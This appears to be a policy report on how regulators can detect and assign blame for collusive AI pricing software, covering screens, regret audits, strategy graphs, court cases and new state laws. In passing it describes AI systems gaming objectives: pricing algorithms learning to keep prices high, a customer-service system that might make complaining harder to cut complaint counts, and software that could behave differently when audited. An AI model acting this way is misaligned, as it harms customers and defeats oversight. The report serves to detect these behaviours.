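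The OECD reports that many authorities often do not announce their screening at all, for fear that companies will become more creative. But a screen that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, outside researchers cannot check its error rates, and buyers cannot use it themselves. Some buyers want to use screens. In 2022, Harrington and Imhof reported that the German railway company Deutsche Bahn was developing its own after discovering cartels among its suppliers.

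A screen may not stay secret, because firms can learn about it from the cases an authority brings, and court proceedings may reveal how the authority found them. A secret screen can also become outdated, as Korea's did when its criteria still reflected old cases.

The value of secrecy depends on how much profit a cartel must give up to beat the screen. An authority has good reason to hide the details of a test based on losing bids, because a cartel can change those bids for free, but less reason to hide a test that a cartel can pass only by lowering its price. The main guarantee of safe tests does not rely on secrecy, since in the model cartels know the test and adapt to it. But as the $50 example shows, a cartel may give up little profit to pass a published safe test.

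Another benefit of publishing a screen is that developers can design AI pricing software to meet it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) considers a proposal to require sellers to use pricing algorithms that pass an audit of their regret. Sellers would struggle to comply if the test were secret. An authority could publish this test and keep some other screens private to check whether compliant software still overcharges customers.

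### Why companies may report fewer incidents

When regulators rely on companies to report harm, a company can improve its record by reporting less. The CMA says the risk of penalties gives cartel members another reason to hide what they do. UK penalties include fines of up to 10% of global turnover and prison sentences of up to five years. Most AI incidents are not crimes, but companies have the same incentive to hide them if reporting one leads to a fine or closer supervision.

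Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in penalties and lost business, while hiding it costs $20 million if the regulator finds out. Hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the regulator doubles the cost of reporting but not the penalty for hiding, that threshold rises to 20%. Tougher penalties for incidents could therefore reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer.

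A company can also avoid filing reports without hiding anything if it doesn't look for incidents, because the deadlines in the EU and California start only once it knows of one. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents, but one monitors its systems closely and finds 30 while the other finds 10. If the regulator fines them the same amount for each report, the more careful company pays three times as much.

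AI could make this worse without anyone intending it. If a company trains a customer service system to keep complaints low, the system might learn to solve customers' problems or to make complaining difficult, since either would reduce the number of complaints.

Competition authorities reduce the incentive to hide by offering leniency to cartel members that confess. An AI regulator could similarly reserve its largest penalties for late or missing reports. It could also compare companies' reports with records they do not control, such as insurance claims or hospital data. If a company's reports fall by half but injury claims involving its product do not, the drop is probably due to worse reporting rather than less harm.

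## From a flagged market to a responsible AI system

A screen can show that prices in a market are suspicious. To fine somebody or order a change to the software, a regulator also has to identify who caused the high prices and show that they broke the law. How much more evidence it needs depends on the law and on its access to the firms' systems.

### What a flag is worth in law

A flag can help justify a raid, as it did for the South African cement cartel, or support a complaint in court. It is much weaker as proof, because cartel law in the US and the EU prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices.

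In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused US telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ruled that the companies' similar behavior was not enough for the case to proceed, because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement. This is a particular problem with pricing software, because plaintiffs may need evidence about the software to pass this test, but usually get to see a defendant's code and internal documents only after passing it.

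EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but a concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) cites an EU statement that producers may take their competitors' present or foreseeable conduct into account when they set prices.

Courts tolerate tacit collusion partly because they do not know how to stop it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes a 1988 opinion by the US judge Stephen Breyer, who asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

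US courts can still infer an agreement from parallel prices if other evidence points to one. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* describes a private dinner at which a Washington real estate broker told competitors that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7% and did not care what they did. Several of them followed. Nobody had made a promise, but the announcement did not help customers and the broker could easily have avoided it. A price screen could have detected the matching commissions, but it would not have shown what the broker said at the dinner.

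### Seller, vendor or shared model

In 2015, US prosecutors charged a man who sold posters on Amazon and had agreed with competitors to coordinate prices using simple algorithms. The conspirators had discussed the plan, so prosecutors had a conventional agreement to prove. But if the software at two German fuel stations learned separately to match price cuts, investigators who carried out a raid might find no evidence of an agreement, only invoices from a software company.

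The regulator would then have to work out who was responsible. A seller may have chosen settings that keep prices high, or a vendor may have designed its product to coordinate its customers. Both sellers might also be using the same general-purpose AI model, whose developer may not know that it is setting fuel prices. Responsibility can also be shared, because a seller that writes its own prompt for a language model has some control over the result, as experiments by Fish and colleagues showed.

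Comparing markets can narrow the possible causes. If margins rise only where neighboring stations use the same vendor, the vendor is the natural suspect. If they rise wherever both stations use learning software of any kind, the problem probably isn't specific to one product. And if they rise at one retailer's stations regardless of the product, the retailer's settings or managers may be to blame. The regulator can make these comparisons only if it knows which software each station uses.

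Even then, it may need to examine the software itself. In one case against Yardi, which sells rent-setting software, a federal court allowed renters to pursue a claim that landlords had agreed to give Yardi their sensitive data and adopt the inflated rents it generated. In October 2025, a California court ruled for Yardi in a separate case because, as Chen explains, the plaintiffs could not prove from its source code that landlords had shared confidential information through the software. Rent data could not have shown whether landlords had shared information this way.

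Cases can also end without a ruling on who was responsible. A court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the renters' case against RealPage and large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still pursuing their own claims and argue that RealPage's settlement with the federal government does not affect those claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

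### Should tacit collusion by algorithms count as an agreement?

Sethi argues that US courts could treat it as one without new legislation. In this view, tacit collusion between humans is legal for two practical reasons: courts cannot reliably distinguish it from independent decisions, and they cannot prohibit it without controlling prices. Neither reason applies to algorithms, because experts can examine or test an algorithm, and a court can order a firm to redesign it without setting the firm's prices. Adopting a collusive algorithm would then be an avoidable act, like the announcement at the dinner.

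Sethi proposes a different test for each kind of software:

- If a programmer wrote the pricing rules, experts would look in the code for rules that make a firm's prices depend on its rivals' in a collusive way.
- If separate systems learned to set prices, the court would run them in a simulated market to see whether they learn to reward high prices and punish low ones.
- If competitors use the same vendor, the court would check whether the users' average price rises as more firms adopt the software.

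The test for shared vendors needs only prices and adoption dates, so it would give outcome data far more legal weight than they have now. But prices could also rise with adoption if landlords tend to buy the software when demand is growing. A court would probably have to rule out such explanations, as Calder-Wang and Kim tried to do.

The simulation test has a different weakness. A court that looked only for rewards and punishments would clear algorithms that keep prices high without punishing anyone, even though customers were paying too much.

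A common objection is that the law should treat software and people alike. In 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may watch competitors' prices and respond to them, a computer may too. Critics of regulation also point out that no court would ban binoculars just because two gas station owners used them to read each other's signs.

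Sethi replies that binoculars only collect information, while an algorithm also contains the rule for using it. This is convincing if the rule is written down and has no competitive purpose. But Sethi also relies on Harrington's view that what makes an algorithm collusive seems quite distinct from what makes it efficient, and this is less certain. Matching a rival's price cut within minutes can be fierce competition or retaliation, and the same few lines of code could do both.

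Chen thinks collusion is the wrong framework. The simulation results depend heavily on how researchers design the market and the algorithms, and software can raise prices in ways that do not resemble a conspiracy. For example, a firm that commits to a fixed pricing rule may change how its rivals price without any coordination. Chen would regulate features such as the data an algorithm uses and the role of outside vendors. This would avoid arguments about whether software can agree to anything, but legislators would have to know which features cause harm.

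Courts have not adopted Sethi's theory so far. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotel prices, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors do not form an illegal agreement just by subscribing to the same pricing service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

### New laws on shared pricing software

Even so, California and New York became the first states to directly prohibit certain uses of pricing algorithms, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). The table draws on Chen and Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

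| State | Takes effect | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| New York | December 15, 2025 | Software that combines data from two or more landlords to recommend rents, even if the data are public |
| California | January 1, 2026 | Shared pricing software that uses competitors' data, if it is part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces a firm into adopting its prices |
| Connecticut | January 1, 2026 | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies |
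| New Jersey | July 1, 2027 | Certain forms of coordination on residential rents, including through algorithms |

California's law covers every industry and makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs suing under the state's cartel law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Plaintiffs with a suspicious price pattern and evidence that competitors used the same software are therefore more likely to get access to the software. They still have to prove a conspiracy to win on that basis.

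In Connecticut, a violation depends on what data the software uses. The state doesn't have to prove that rents were too high, but it cannot prove a violation from rents alone. A screen could only help it decide whose software to inspect first.

Restricting data may not be enough to prevent collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the economist Matteo Courthoud found that simulated algorithms can keep prices high without reacting to a rival. An algorithm learns a strategy in which cutting its own price leads to a period of low profits, so it has no reason to cut. A ban on using competitors' data would not affect this behavior.

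The laws could also restrict too much. Chen warns that New York's law could cover ordinary analysis of public rents, and RealPage has sued on free-speech grounds to block that law and a similar one in Berkeley, California. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would presume an illegal agreement when firms use pricing software that draws on competitors' private data. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025 after it failed to pass in the previous session.

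Outside housing, none of these measures clearly prohibits two sellers from using separate algorithms that react to each other's public prices. Some German fuel stations may have done this.

### Auditing one seller's prices and sales

A regulator with a seller's price and sales records can run a regret audit, which checks whether the seller would have earned more by charging less. A cartel member often would have, because it keeps its price high, expecting the other members to do the same.

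Hartline and colleagues measure the lost profit with calibrated regret. They consider every rule that replaces each price the seller charged with some other price, such as "charge $50 instead of $60 and leave all other prices alone". Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule, with rivals' prices held fixed:

calibrated regret = average profit under the best replacement rule − average profit actually earned

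A simulated market from their paper shows how this works, with all amounts multiplied by 100 and prices in steps of $5. Each buyer values each of two products at a random amount between $0 and $100 and buys whichever is the better deal, or neither if both cost more than they are worth to them. The first seller's product costs $10 to supply and the second's costs $20. If the sellers compete, they charge about $50 and $55. Suppose they charge $60 and $65 instead. The next table shows how the first seller would do at different prices if its rival stayed at $65.

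| First seller's price | Share of buyers | Profit per buyer in the market if cost is $10 | Profit per buyer in the market if cost is $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43.9% | $17.55 | $8.78 |
| $55 | 38.9% | $17.49 | $9.72 |
| $60 | 33.9% | $16.94 | $10.16 |
| $65 | 28.9% | $15.88 | $10.11 |

With a cost of $10, the seller could earn $17.55 by charging $50, but it earns only $16.94 by charging $60. Its calibrated regret is therefore $0.61 per buyer.

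A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned from the best single price, but some colluding sellers could pass it. Suppose the first seller can recognize buyers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and charges everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, because a single price cannot suit both groups. But the seller would have earned more by charging the second group $60, and calibrated regret reveals this because it is calculated separately for each price the seller charged.

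The audit helps with attribution because it assesses each seller separately. As with safe tests, a competitive seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* discusses a case in which one seller manipulates another's algorithm into charging high prices. The manipulator fails the audit, but the manipulated seller can pass it.

Because the audit doesn't require evidence of punishment, it can also catch algorithms that keep prices high only because they never tried lower ones. But an honest seller with a badly designed algorithm could also fail. The 2025 paper argues that this is acceptable because algorithms that pass are readily available, though a small shop's owner might reasonably disagree.

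### How much data a regret audit needs

Sales records show how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at another price. To estimate this, Hartline and colleagues require the seller's algorithm to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each one. Suppose the algorithm has a 5% probability of charging $50 in each round, or opportunity to sell. Over 1,000 rounds, it might charge $50 about 50 times and make 22 sales at that price. Dividing 22 by 0.05 gives an estimate of 440 sales if it had charged $50 in every round.

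Estimates based on rarely used prices are unreliable, so the audit can require a huge amount of data. The following number of rounds is enough to guarantee a reliable result:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error, r is the regret the regulator will tolerate, and π is the probability that the seller assigns to its least likely price. With this much data, a seller whose true regret is below r will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail.

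Suppose a seller has five possible prices up to $100 and uses each at least 5% of the time. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance of error and tolerates regret of $5, the formula gives about 61 million rounds. A website with a million visitors a day could supply them in two months, but a fuel station that set a new price every ten minutes would need more than 1,100 years. An audit sensitive enough to detect the $0.61 regret of the seller in the example would need about 17 billion rounds.

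These numbers guarantee reliability even in very unfavorable conditions, and an audit may often work with fewer rounds. To collect the data, the seller could use each of five prices at least 5% of the time by choosing its price completely at random in a quarter of rounds, but this would lower its profits and subject customers to arbitrary price changes.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes the requirement that a seller use every price. If a seller never charges a particular price, the regulator assumes the worst case for the seller, which is that it would have sold as much at that price as it did at the next lower price it tried. A seller can then avoid prices it dislikes, but it may fail the audit if it has not tried enough alternatives to show that its prices were reasonable.

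### How an unknown cost can hide a high price

The last column of the profit table shows a more basic problem. If the product costs $30 to supply, $60 is the most profitable price and the seller has no regret. A regulator that knows only that the cost is between $10 and $30 would have to pass the seller, because the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the seller the least regret.

The 2025 paper found the same problem with Q-learning sellers in this market. Over a million rounds, the sellers usually settled on prices of $60 and $65. The first seller's estimated regret was about $1.20 at its true cost of $10, including losses from its random experiments, but only about $0.30 at an assumed cost of $30. At a regret threshold of $0.60, this seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered $30 plausible.

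The algorithm had the correct cost, so the seller could benefit from the regulator's ignorance without lying. A regulator could use invoices or industry data to narrow the range, although this would be harder for apartments than for fuel.

### Using the experiments that algorithms run

Courthoud proposes another test, which is to retrain one seller's algorithm while keeping its rival's fixed. In simulations, when the sellers had been colluding, the retrained algorithm found a more profitable strategy, usually a more competitive one. When they had been competing, its strategy did not change.

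Unlike a regret audit, retraining accounts for how the rival reacts to a different price. It works because algorithms learn imperfect punishments, which a retrained algorithm can learn to exploit. If a rival's punishments made every price cut unprofitable, retraining might not find a better strategy, and the test would miss the collusion.

A regulator would need working copies of both companies' algorithms to do this, which is a demanding requirement. Courthoud therefore developed a version that needs only past data from one algorithm. While an algorithm is learning, it often tries unusual prices, and each one is a small natural experiment that shows how profits and later prices respond. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that the test was extremely successful in simulations.

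The regulator would have to obtain records from the learning period, which could be long over by the time a screen flags the market. The test may also be less useful for language models, which may not try many unusual prices.

### Mapping how pricing software responds

A regulator that can query a fixed copy of each seller's software can find out how the software would respond to prices that never came up in the market. The regulator enters every possible combination of recent prices and records what each seller would charge next. The resulting map is called a strategy graph.

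Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, medium or high price, so there are nine possible pairs of prices. If the sellers compete, all nine pairs might lead straight to both charging the low price. If they collude, they keep charging the high price once both are charging it, but after most other pairs, both charge the low price for one period as punishment and then return to the high one. The table compares these two maps from one period's prices to the next.

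| Measure | Competing sellers | Colluding sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that lead directly to the usual prices | 9 | 2 |
| Largest number of pairs that pass through the same point on the way back | 1 | 8 |
| Average number of steps back to the usual prices | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The regulator can calculate these measures without knowing costs or demand, which avoids the main weakness of a regret audit. It doesn't even need to know which prices are high.

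Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the measures in August 2026 on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 possible prices each. They varied how patient the sellers were, so that some pairs learned to compete and others to collude, and compared the measures with the collusion index, which is based on profits. The correlation with the index was +0.67 for the size of the bottleneck, −0.67 for the number of price pairs leading directly to the usual prices, and +0.57 for the number of steps.

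These correlations are strong, but neither of the two best measures alone explains half of the variation in the index, since 0.67 squared is 0.45. The bottleneck was clearest in the most collusive cases. Among the most patient sellers with an index above 0.8, a typical map had 224 pairs outside the usual prices, and 223 of them led back through the same point.

The researchers also matched the most patient sellers with rivals they had not trained with. The average collusion index was 0.14 for these new pairs, compared with 0.65 for the original ones. A court using Sethi's simulation test might therefore see competitive prices when it tested one seller's software against a substitute rival, even if the software colluded in the real market. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the collusion came from how two algorithms had adapted to each other and not from either one alone.

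### What a strategy graph can miss

Strategy graphs are better for deciding what to investigate than for proving harm. The study does not give a threshold that works across markets, and a bottleneck could come from an arbitrary response to prices that almost never occur. The measures also miss collusion in which a single price cut would end cooperation forever. In the small market with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria the measures classified as competitive contained a threat of this kind, although the Q-learning sellers rarely learned one.

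Real software may also be harder to map than the fixed policies in the study, which always give the same answer to the same prices. Real systems may keep learning or choose prices partly at random. The map also grows quickly with more sellers and longer memories. Two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 possible combinations, but five sellers with a memory of two periods have about 577 billion. A regulator could test a sample of them but might miss the few that reveal a punishment.

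The regulator must also make sure that the copy it queries matches the software that sets prices. Hartline and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. The regulator could feed the copy the market's real price history and compare the prices it produces with those the seller charged. If they differ, either the copy is wrong or somebody overrode the software. Matching prices would be some evidence that the copy is accurate, but it could still differ from the real system in situations that had never come up.

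### Registers, identifiers and logs

Some cheaper measures would make ordinary outcome data much more useful. The simplest is a confidential register of the pricing software each firm uses, listing the vendor, underlying AI model, version and dates of use. This would extend the census that Clark and Ershov recommend for fuel-pricing software to other industries.

No general register of pricing software seems to exist yet, but many firms may soon have the information needed to build one. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to list every system that sets or recommends prices and record whether it uses competitors' data. Regulators should be careful about publishing a register, since firms that want to collude could use it to choose the same vendor as their competitors.

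Some new laws require sellers to label prices instead. Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Connecticut will require a similar notice for some online prices from July 2027. A regulator that collected prices from websites could record these labels too. But the labels do not identify the algorithm, and they are not required for a price that is the same for everyone, such as the price on a fuel station's sign.

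Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms' transaction reports to identify the algorithm responsible for a trading decision. An AI agent that bids or sets prices could carry a similar identifier naming its operator, model and version. This would help regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market and notice when apparently separate companies rely on the same model. Operators could give false information, so regulators would need to check some of the identifiers against contracts with AI companies or payments to them.

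Logs would help explain individual decisions. For a regret audit, a log has to include each price, the probability of choosing it and the resulting sales. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* suggests that vendors could also be required to record the costs that sellers enter into their software, which would reduce the uncertainty about costs that lets high prices pass the audit. For systems based on language models, the log should also include the prompt.

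The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but that category doesn't include fuel or rent pricing. Six months would also be too short for a case like the German one, where margins took about a year to start rising and the records of how the algorithms had learned could be gone by then.

Keeping several years of full records could be expensive, but a company could cheaply keep a copy of each version of its software. Whenever it put a new version into use, it could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software's files. A regulator that later asked to query an old version could recalculate the code to check that the company had not altered the copy.
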